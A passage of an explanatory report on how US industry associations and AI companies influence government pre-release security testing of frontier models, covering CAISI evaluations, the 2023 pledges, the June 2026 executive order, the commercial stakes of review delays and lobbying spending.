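# How industry associations shape government pre-release security testing and oversight of AI models

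## Industry associations and government testing of AI models before release

An industry association, or trade association, is a membership body that companies fund to represent their shared interests to government. Several such bodies in the United States take part in the debate over pre-release testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses in its safeguards before its developer offers it to the public. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. A model that can find security flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so governments want early access to such models. The companies that build, sell and use them have a commercial stake in whether a developer may refuse testing, how long testing delays a launch, which agency carries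 it out, and who else may use the model in the meantime.

### What an industry association is

Section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code exempts trade associations from income tax as "business leagues". To qualify, the IRS says, an association must work to improve conditions for a whole line of business. It may not exist to perform services for individual persons or to market a single brand, and none of its net earnings may go to a private owner. According to Ballotpedia's *501(c)(6)*, membership dues are a significant source of funding for these associations.

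An association may lobby without losing its tax exemption if the lobbying is relevant to its purpose. It may have to tell members how much of their dues went to lobbying or pay a "proxy tax" on that amount. This rule is meant to stop US companies, which generally cannot deduct lobbying costs from their taxable income, from deducting the same costs as dues.

Eleven associations matter most here:

- The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other businesses.
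- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, among them chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier AI developers.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet, computing and communications companies.
- TechNet is a network of technology chief executives and senior executives that lobbies in Washington and in the states.
- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents software, data and publishing businesses.
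- NetChoice represents online businesses and often sues states over their internet laws.
- Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group that places itself on the centre-left.
- ACT, also called The App Association, speaks for small developers of apps and connected devices.
- The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every size and sector.
- Business Roundtable is an association of the chief executives of large US companies.
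- The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop and deploy frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum differs from the larger associations, whose members come from every part of the AI market and do not always want the same things. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* lists a willingness to share research with the others among their conditions for new members. The founders' goals were mostly technical: safety research, best practices and a public library of material on evaluation. Anthropic, which calls the Forum "the industry body for frontier AI companies", promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to use it to share a method for detecting nuclear misuse.

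Other organisations without business members debate the same questions. Think tanks publish their own researchers' analysis. For example, Rosen and O'Brien of the think tank IAPS assessed a new order on AI in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, on the day the order was released. Advocacy groups campaign for a cause or for consumers. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for compulsory independent audits and "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government.

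Individual companies also lobby for themselves, and only the developer of a model can give a government access to it. Associations influence the general rules, such as what a statute requires, which office receives money, and what officials may ask of every developer.

### How associations put their case

An industry association's quickest tool is a public statement. On the day the White House announced a set of AI safety pledges in July 2023, BSA, which counts Microsoft among its members, welcomed the administration's efforts to set rules for high-risk AI. It added that "enterprise software companies" looked forward to working on legislation, the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). BSA thus endorsed the general direction of policy and claimed a role in drafting legislation without committing its members to anything.

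Letters to Congress or an agency allow more detail, and several associations can sign one together to show how widely businesses share a view. Testimony puts a position on the official record. When ITI's senior vice president, Mike Flynn, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, most of his prepared text concerned export controls, trade and investment. He made one request on testing, which was that Congress "codify and increase funding for" the government's AI testing office (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Codifying the office would write it into statute, so a later administration could not abolish it on its own.

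Agencies also invite written comments, usually before issuing a regulation and sometimes before writing guidance. The testing office has asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Private meetings leave the smallest public record. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby above a certain scale to file quarterly reports on their spending and the issues they raised, but the reports do not record what anyone said. Association events can also make it easier for officials to meet executives. In April 2026, most heads of the largest US banks were in Washington for a meeting of their advocacy group, the Financial Services Forum, when the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called them to an urgent discussion of a new AI model. Bloomberg's *Bessent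 Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) made the discussion public three days later, citing unnamed sources.

### How pre-release testing works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has often examined the same models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A dispute later arose over whether CAISI or an intelligence agency should lead this work.

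To begin testing, the developer and the agency sign a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The developer then gives government staff access to the model for a limited period.

How much it opens makes a great difference. The public version of a model declines many harmful requests, so a tester with only that version can learn how well the refusals hold but little about what the model could do without them. For this reason developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), listed what it had supplied to American and British testers:

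- models at several levels of protection, from none to full
- prototypes of safeguards not yet in use
- internal documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses the company already knew about
- the live scores that its filters gave to each exchange.

OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts for British tests of its defences against biological misuse. The company acknowledged in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that this let the testers continue where a real attacker would have lost access.

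An early case was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The US and British institutes asked the model factual questions, gave it software tools and multi-step tasks to complete as an agent, and had scientific experts watch it work. They also tried "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In cybersecurity, the US team set it 40 publicly available challenges. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that it solved 32.5 per cent of them, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The model solved 36 per cent of the "apprentice"-level challenges, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model.

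Eighteen months later, the British institute recorded much stronger results when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced but withheld from general release. The first exercise was "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

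A real intrusion combines many skills that capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

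These figures could overstate or understate the model's abilities. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit for each attempt. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and raised the score on The Last Ones to 6 of 10. The April results applied to only one version of the model and were out of date within about a month.

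Testers report to the developer first. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. British testers and OpenAI engineers met roughly weekly through the summer of 2025. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement or the training of its filters in response. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but did its attack testing on the released version, so customers were already using it when CAISI found the flaws. One finding at Anthropic led the company to restructure its safeguards. These accounts come from the companies themselves, which published them on the same day in September 2025 and had an interest in showing that voluntary testing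 works, but the accounts are specific about what the testers found and what the companies changed.

The testers have no formal power over the release itself. In 2024 the US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. Anthropic had that finding before it released the model on October 22, and a summary became public on November 19. The decision to release was Anthropic's alone. It was not necessarily reckless, since other models had the same weakness and developers have other ways to prevent misuse. NIST describes the aim of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified two further limits of the 2024 agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

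### From the 2023 commitments to Mythos

The voluntary approach began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would submit their systems to security testing, "carried out in part by independent experts", before release. The companies did not specify who the experts would be or who would enforce the pledge. James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media doubted that a voluntary pledge would bind anyone. Some smaller competitors worried instead that only the largest companies could afford to comply with regulation.

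On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The reports had to cover the developer's plans for training and how it would protect that training, the ownership and security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and the results of the developer's own adversarial testing, including tests of whether the model could discover and exploit software flaws (Federal Register, 2023). Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers did not have to hand over the model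 or wait for permission to release it.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after the order. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also advise the companies on possible safety improvements.

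President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 presidential actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duty, but the testing agreements survived because they were voluntary.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also continued, under a new name and with a different emphasis. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". But the mandate in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It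 also directed CAISI to serve as companies' main point of contact in the government and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, two tasks that suited the industry.

Mythos strained this arrangement. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and needed better safeguards before its users could safely deploy models of that class at scale. Instead, it gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme.

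The bank chiefs' meeting in Washington took place the same day. That Friday, Canada's central bank held a discussion with the country's lenders, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned continuing talks with US officials but presented the restriction as the company's choice. Under either account, no statute required the delay or would have let the government impose one through CAISI's agreements.

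The federal government's attitude changed quickly after that. On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a day after reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance before release. On June 2 Trump signed an order that asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the order expressly says it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

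## What the associations' members want

Most of the eleven associations represent companies that compete with one another. Government review of a new AI model would cost some of those companies money, give others an advantage and barely affect the rest. An association has to combine these interests into one position, and how it does so influences what it asks for.

### How an association reaches a position

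Many associations charge large companies higher dues than small ones, but outsiders rarely learn the amounts. For a story based on 2003 lobbying data, the trade publication eWeek contacted technology companies about their memberships, and none would disclose what they paid. Intel then belonged to BSA, ITI, TechNet, the US Chamber of Commerce and at least five other groups. A company with that many memberships can promote a position through whichever group is most receptive to it.

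An association's main funders sometimes differ from the companies it claims to speak for. ACT represents small developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding. Chamber of Progress's partner companies include OpenAI and Apple, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

Typically, an association's staff draft a position, a committee of members' lobbyists and lawyers comments on it, and a board settles any serious dispute. Large companies, unlike most start-ups with ten employees, have enough policy staff to attend every committee.

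The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests organise more easily than others. A favourable rule benefits every company in an industry, including those that paid nothing to obtain it, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Small groups can overcome this problem because one member may gain enough to justify paying most of the cost, and members notice who contributes nothing. Large groups usually need to offer something that only members receive, such as market information, training or introductions to officials.

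On Olson's account, the few frontier developers should find it easy to organise around testing. The thousands of small firms that use their models should find it hard, even if their combined stake is larger, because no single firm gains much from lobbying. A small-business association that depends on one very large company fits this pattern. Banks and manufacturers are better placed than start-ups because they already pay for associations, which can add AI to their other work at little extra cost.

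Olson's theory is more useful for predicting who will organise than what they will ask for. In *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), a book about tariff disputes in the 1950s, Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found that associations with members on both sides often avoided taking a position. An unhappy member can leave and stop paying dues. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Amazon, Facebook and many smaller online companies, stayed out of the antitrust debate because its members disagreed. It closed at the end of 2021, shortly after Microsoft and Uber left.

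ITI's Senate testimony in June 2026 offered a compromise that members with different interests in distillation could accept. Distillation means using one model's outputs to train another. Developers of closed models want to stop Chinese competitors from copying them this way, while many other companies use distillation legitimately. Flynn called the foreign copying "deeply concerning" and urged Congress to act, but also asked for consultation with industry so that any law would be "scoped carefully".

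Members with conflicting interests can also agree on a request when someone else pays for it, as with ITI's request for more CAISI funding. Taxpayers would provide the money, developers would get more capable testers, and other members would take on no new duties.

### Frontier developers and the cost of delay

Frontier developers are the only members that would have to submit a model for testing. In return, government specialists look for dangerous flaws at no charge, sometimes with knowledge the company lacks, and the company can tell customers that it cooperated. But the developer must commit staff, trust the government with valuable secrets and possibly postpone a launch.

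How much a delay hurts a developer depends on how long its model would have stayed ahead of competitors. A review that delays release by 30 days uses up a third of the lead if a rival will match the model 90 days after it is ready, but about 8 per cent if the rival will take a year.

Whether the rival faces the same review also matters. In this invented example, the leader's model is ready on day 0 and the rival's on day 90, and the leader earns an extra $10 million for each day it is ahead.

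| Who undergoes the 30-day review | Leader releases | Rival releases | Length of lead | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days | $900 million |
| Leader only | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days | $600 million |
| Both companies | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days | $900 million, 30 days later |
| Rival only | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days | $1.2 billion |

A review of the leader alone costs it $300 million, whereas a review of both companies only delays its money, which costs it about $7 million at 10 per cent annual interest. The rival also loses less under a common rule than if it alone were reviewed, because its 30-day delay no longer extends the leader's time without competition.

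This result could change if a competitor is exempt from the rule. A foreign developer or an open-weight project outside it could still catch up on day 90, and the leader would lose the full 30 days against that competitor. A capability threshold could have a similar effect by covering the strongest model and exempting one just below it. But a review may delay release by much less than its nominal length, since government testers can work while the developer completes its own tests.

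Voluntary review puts a more cautious developer at a competitive disadvantage if it volunteers and a close rival declines. A developer that already intends to test thoroughly therefore has a commercial reason to want the same duty for everyone, which may be one reason some company leaders favour binding rules. A developer that would rather test less, or that expects to be reviewed more slowly than its rivals, has an incentive to oppose such a duty.

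Companies' public behaviour is consistent with this mixture of interests. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some AI companies favour more oversight than others. An association of frontier developers can therefore agree more easily that reviews should be short, predictable and confidential than on whether they should be compulsory.

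### Software, security, cloud and chip companies

Many of BSA's members build their products on frontier models that they did not develop. A review delays access to a new model for them and their competitors alike. They have more to lose from a rule that treats every company that adapts or resells a model as its developer. They therefore have good reason to support testing in principle while asking that the duties fall on the original developer. Microsoft is an exception because it also develops frontier models.

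When a model can find software flaws, these companies also want to use it before attackers can, because many of the flaws will be in their own products. Security firms also have a commercial motive, since early access can help them improve the products they sell to everyone else. For these firms, early access could be worth far more than the few weeks that a review takes.

Cloud and chip companies earn money whichever model succeeds. A delay to one model may only shift demand to another, but a rule that slowed the whole industry would reduce the need for computing. Flynn told the Senate that regulating models would affect how cloud companies allocate computing resources and plan data centres, which would in turn affect the chip market. Flynn did not estimate how large the effect would be. A 30-day review seems unlikely to change plans for a data centre that will operate for many years, but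 an open-ended power to block releases could.

These companies also worry about customers abroad. In the same testimony, Flynn opposed a bill that would require companies to track exported AI chips, because it would create the impression that the US government was gaining control over American technology. He said European officials were already considering their dependence on foreign cloud services because they feared an American "kill switch". He did not apply this argument to model testing, but a company that sells American AI in Europe would have similar reasons to prefer review by a civilian standards office over review by an intelligence agency, which foreign customers may suspect of doing more than testing.

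Some members have several of these interests at once. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models, rent out computing and sell software, so departments within each company may disagree about a testing rule before the company takes the question to an association. ITI has the same problem on a larger scale because its members work at every layer of the industry. Flynn warned that "overly broad measures" for one layer could harm the others. Such a general warning suits ITI, since its members would dispute almost any more specific statement about who should carry the burden.

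### Start-ups that build on other companies' models

A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a legal research tool, does not have to submit anything for review. It has to wait for the new model, but so do competing start-ups, so the delay hurts each of them relatively little. A 30-day review followed by a normal public release also keeps the start-up level with larger competitors. But if those competitors get privileged access for the 30 days, they can redesign their products and sign customers first.

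The members' second concern is paperwork. A company with a large legal department can absorb the cost of a new reporting duty much more easily than one with no lawyers. Small firms therefore want thresholds high enough to exempt them, and a single set of federal rules.

Morgan Reed, president of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), opposed reviewing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. He called such review "unworkable, duplicative, and especially harmful" for start-ups and small businesses that build tools on frontier models. ACT accepted the voluntary process in the June order but feared that participation could become an unofficial condition of federal contracts or of access to "trusted partner channels".

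ACT offered no figures for the harm to start-ups. Its concern about privileged access is stronger than its concern about mandatory review. Mandatory review of frontier models would fall on their developers and affect ACT's members mainly through later access or higher prices. With privileged access, small firms lose time that their larger competitors do not, whether the system is voluntary or compulsory.

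### Open-weight developers and the July 2026 statement

Review before release is especially difficult for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can correct a problem after launch by adding a filter, banning an account or withdrawing the service. An open-weight developer cannot recall published parameters, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Testers therefore have good reason to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without protections. A phased release is also hard to arrange because one leaked copy would end it.

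These facts strengthen the public case for testing open-weight models before release, because there is no later opportunity. They also give open-weight developers more reason to fear testing. A finding that would lead a closed developer to improve its filters might lead an official to conclude that an open-weight model should not be released at all.

On July 24, 2026, technology companies and organisations published a joint statement called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an early version with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories that day, with OpenAI added. By August 3, more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and Amazon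 had joined, but Anthropic had not.

The signatories made four main arguments for open-weight models:

- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on them without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task.
- They increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider.
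- Outside researchers can examine them and find weaknesses, and defenders need tools as capable as those of attackers.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of a model after publishing it. They opposed a ban and asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions", but supported outside testing and protections based on demonstrated harms. They did not say whether the government should test a model before its developer publishes the weights. The security argument is weakest here, because the public can examine a model only after attackers have the same copy.

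*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) described the statement as "shepherded by Microsoft" and as an effort to discourage the government from limiting open-weight models. Microsoft's role fits its interests as a cloud company, since customers who choose an open-weight model still need somewhere to run it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which all signed, have a similar interest because they sell chips to anyone who runs such models. Application companies such as Notion and Replit can use open-weight models to bargain with the closed-model developers that supply them.

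When the statement first appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and argued that these closed-model leaders would gain most from restrictions. OpenAI and Google soon signed, which makes the division look less sharp. Both have released some open-weight models as well as closed ones, so their interests are mixed. Anthropic sells access only to closed models and has also warned frequently about the dangers of powerful AI, so either commercial interest or concern about safety could explain its absence.

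None of the eleven associations signed the statement. For the Frontier Model Forum, signing would have been awkward because three of its four founders supported the statement and the fourth did not. A one-off coalition avoids that problem because companies that disagree can stay out. It can also take a clearer position than a permanent association. But it has no continuing staff or committees to negotiate the details once an agency starts drafting rules.

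### Banks and other customers

Delaying a model's release can protect banks, even if it costs the developer money. Banks run large and often old software systems, and regulators hold them responsible for failures. If a new model can find flaws in those systems, each day of delay gives banks more time to repair them before criminals obtain the model. That time helps much less if banks don't know what to repair, so they should prefer early access, or early warnings, to a simple postponement.

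Banks' interests change after the repairs. They are also ordinary customers that want the best model at a low price, and they gain nothing from a long review of a model that poses no particular danger to them. They therefore have reason to support a system that reviews few models, acts quickly and shares its findings.

The evidence for this derivation is limited. The urgent meeting in April 2026 showed that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were worried about the banks' exposure to Mythos, but not what the banks wanted from a testing system. The Microsoft page lists none of the largest US banks as signatories. It does list other large customers, including Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens and Uber, which would obviously find cheaper models and a choice of suppliers attractive.

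The US Chamber of Commerce and Business Roundtable represent both technology companies and their customers. A bank, a hospital group and a cloud provider can all support cooperation on security and a single national rule. They are less likely to agree on how long a developer should hold back a dangerous model, since some would lose sales during the delay and others would use the time to protect themselves.

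### What companies and associations spend

Large technology companies spend much more on federal lobbying than the associations that represent only their industry. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives spending totals for April to June 2026 that cover all subjects, not only AI.

| Organisation | Type | Lobbying spending, April to June 2026 |
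|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | Company | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | Company | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Company | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Company | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Company | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | Association | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | Association | $60,000 |

Meta spent more than 13 times as much as TechNet. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any large technology company. Project On Government Oversight calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million over the same three months, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. That total should not be compared with the figures in the table, because the organisation appears to count spending differently. It found a 23 per cent rise from the second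 quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.42 million.

General business associations are much larger. According to the data compiler Legis1, the US Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Business Roundtable spent $37.5 million, and Meta spent $30 million. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* (2026) gives a lower figure for Meta, $26.29 million. By either figure, the Chamber spent more than twice as much as Meta, but it spread the money over subjects from taxes to trade.

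Counts of lobbyists come closer to measuring attention to AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, used disclosure reports to count the people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. There were 3,570, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The US Chamber had 91 such lobbyists, more than any other organisation. ITI had 45 and Business Roundtable 42, compared with 63 for Microsoft, 55 for Meta and 45 for Google. Most of these people also work on other subjects, and a single mention of AI was enough for them to be counted.

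Companies and associations also hire outside lobbying firms, which received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure excludes in-house lobbyists. It may also overstate spending on AI, because Bloomberg Government counts the full income from a lobbying report that lists AI among several issues.

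These figures exclude election spending. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, and dark money groups do so without disclosing their donors.

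None of these totals isolates lobbying on pre-release testing, or separates money spent in favour of oversight from money spent against it. ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June shows why. It lists 14 broad areas, including tax, immigration and space, and names 15 bills under trade. Its entries on AI policy are much less specific, and two of them read only "Issues related to artificial intelligence". ITI reported contacts with the Commerce Department and NIST but did not mention CAISI or model testing, although Flynn had asked the Senate for more CAISI funding that quarter.

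## The case for voluntary review and the executive order of June 2026

Associations disclose little about their views on testing in their lobbying reports, but their public statements are more specific. In the spring of 2026, the White House spent a month debating how far the government should vet AI models before release, which gave the associations an occasion to take a position. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that let developers choose whether to participate.

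### From drug approval to a cancelled signing

AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) cites a May 4 New York Times report that the White House was considering government oversight of AI models before their release. Technology executives and officials would design the process together, and formal government review was one option. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sources at leading companies said they were cooperating, which Axios attributed partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps".

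Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council made the plan sound much stricter on May 6. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said new models that might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective, and cannot sell it in the United States until the agency approves it. The equivalent for AI would be mandatory pre-approval, under which developers could not release a model until an agency permitted it.

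According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, other officials quickly played down the comparison, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, a former AI "czar" who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". A technology industry source in the Axios article wanted settled rules, asking for "some clarity" and objecting to recreating the process "on the fly" for each new model.

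Supporters of stricter review also wrote to Trump. On May 11 Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged him to replace the "voluntary, developer-led" system with structured checks before release. The conservative group Humans First organised a letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. The signatories asked for mandatory testing and government approval, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

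The White House shared a draft order with companies late on May 19 and invited the leaders of five of them to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

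Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), which did not report what Zuckerberg and Musk said. Politico reported that Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

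Not every company wanted to stop the order, and OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One industry source raised narrower objections with Axios, including that the draft gave the Treasury Department a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, although NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had usually led such work. The source also asked whether sharing a model with the US government for up to 90 days would prevent a developer from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

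### How the review period changed

Reports of the May draft differ on how long the review would last and whether developers could refuse it. SiliconANGLE described a review of at least 90 days, and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* referred to "90-day mandatory testing". But the leaked text that Gizmodo published has "up to 90 days", describes the framework as voluntary and already contains the clause against mandatory licensing. More than one version may have circulated, which could explain SiliconANGLE's figure.

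Some AI companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The final order sets the period at "up to 30 days".

The two texts are otherwise almost identical. In the section on frontier models, the only other notable change is that the lead agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats the shorter period as the main difference.

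Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with securing the 30-day period, voluntary participation and a restriction to advanced models. The leaked draft already included voluntary participation and the restriction to advanced models, so Sacks may have won those points before May 21, or the source may have given him too much credit. The texts alone cannot show whose lobbying shortened the period.

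### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a system for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
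2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which receive the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Because the benchmarking process is classified, a developer may not be able to tell on its own whether a model qualifies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", but the order lets officials decide when it is "appropriate" to share their assessments. The choice of the NSA over CAISI to set the threshold caused a separate dispute. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone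 design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the system.

The order requires government access to come with "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers have reasons to want these terms. An outside hacker or a dishonest official could steal the model, and even an honest official could reveal a trade secret or use it for another purpose. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. It added that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. The order leaves the specific terms to a framework that agencies would later design with developers.

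#### What the 30 days come before

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service and CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* describe this correctly. Several other accounts place the 30 days before public release, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick.

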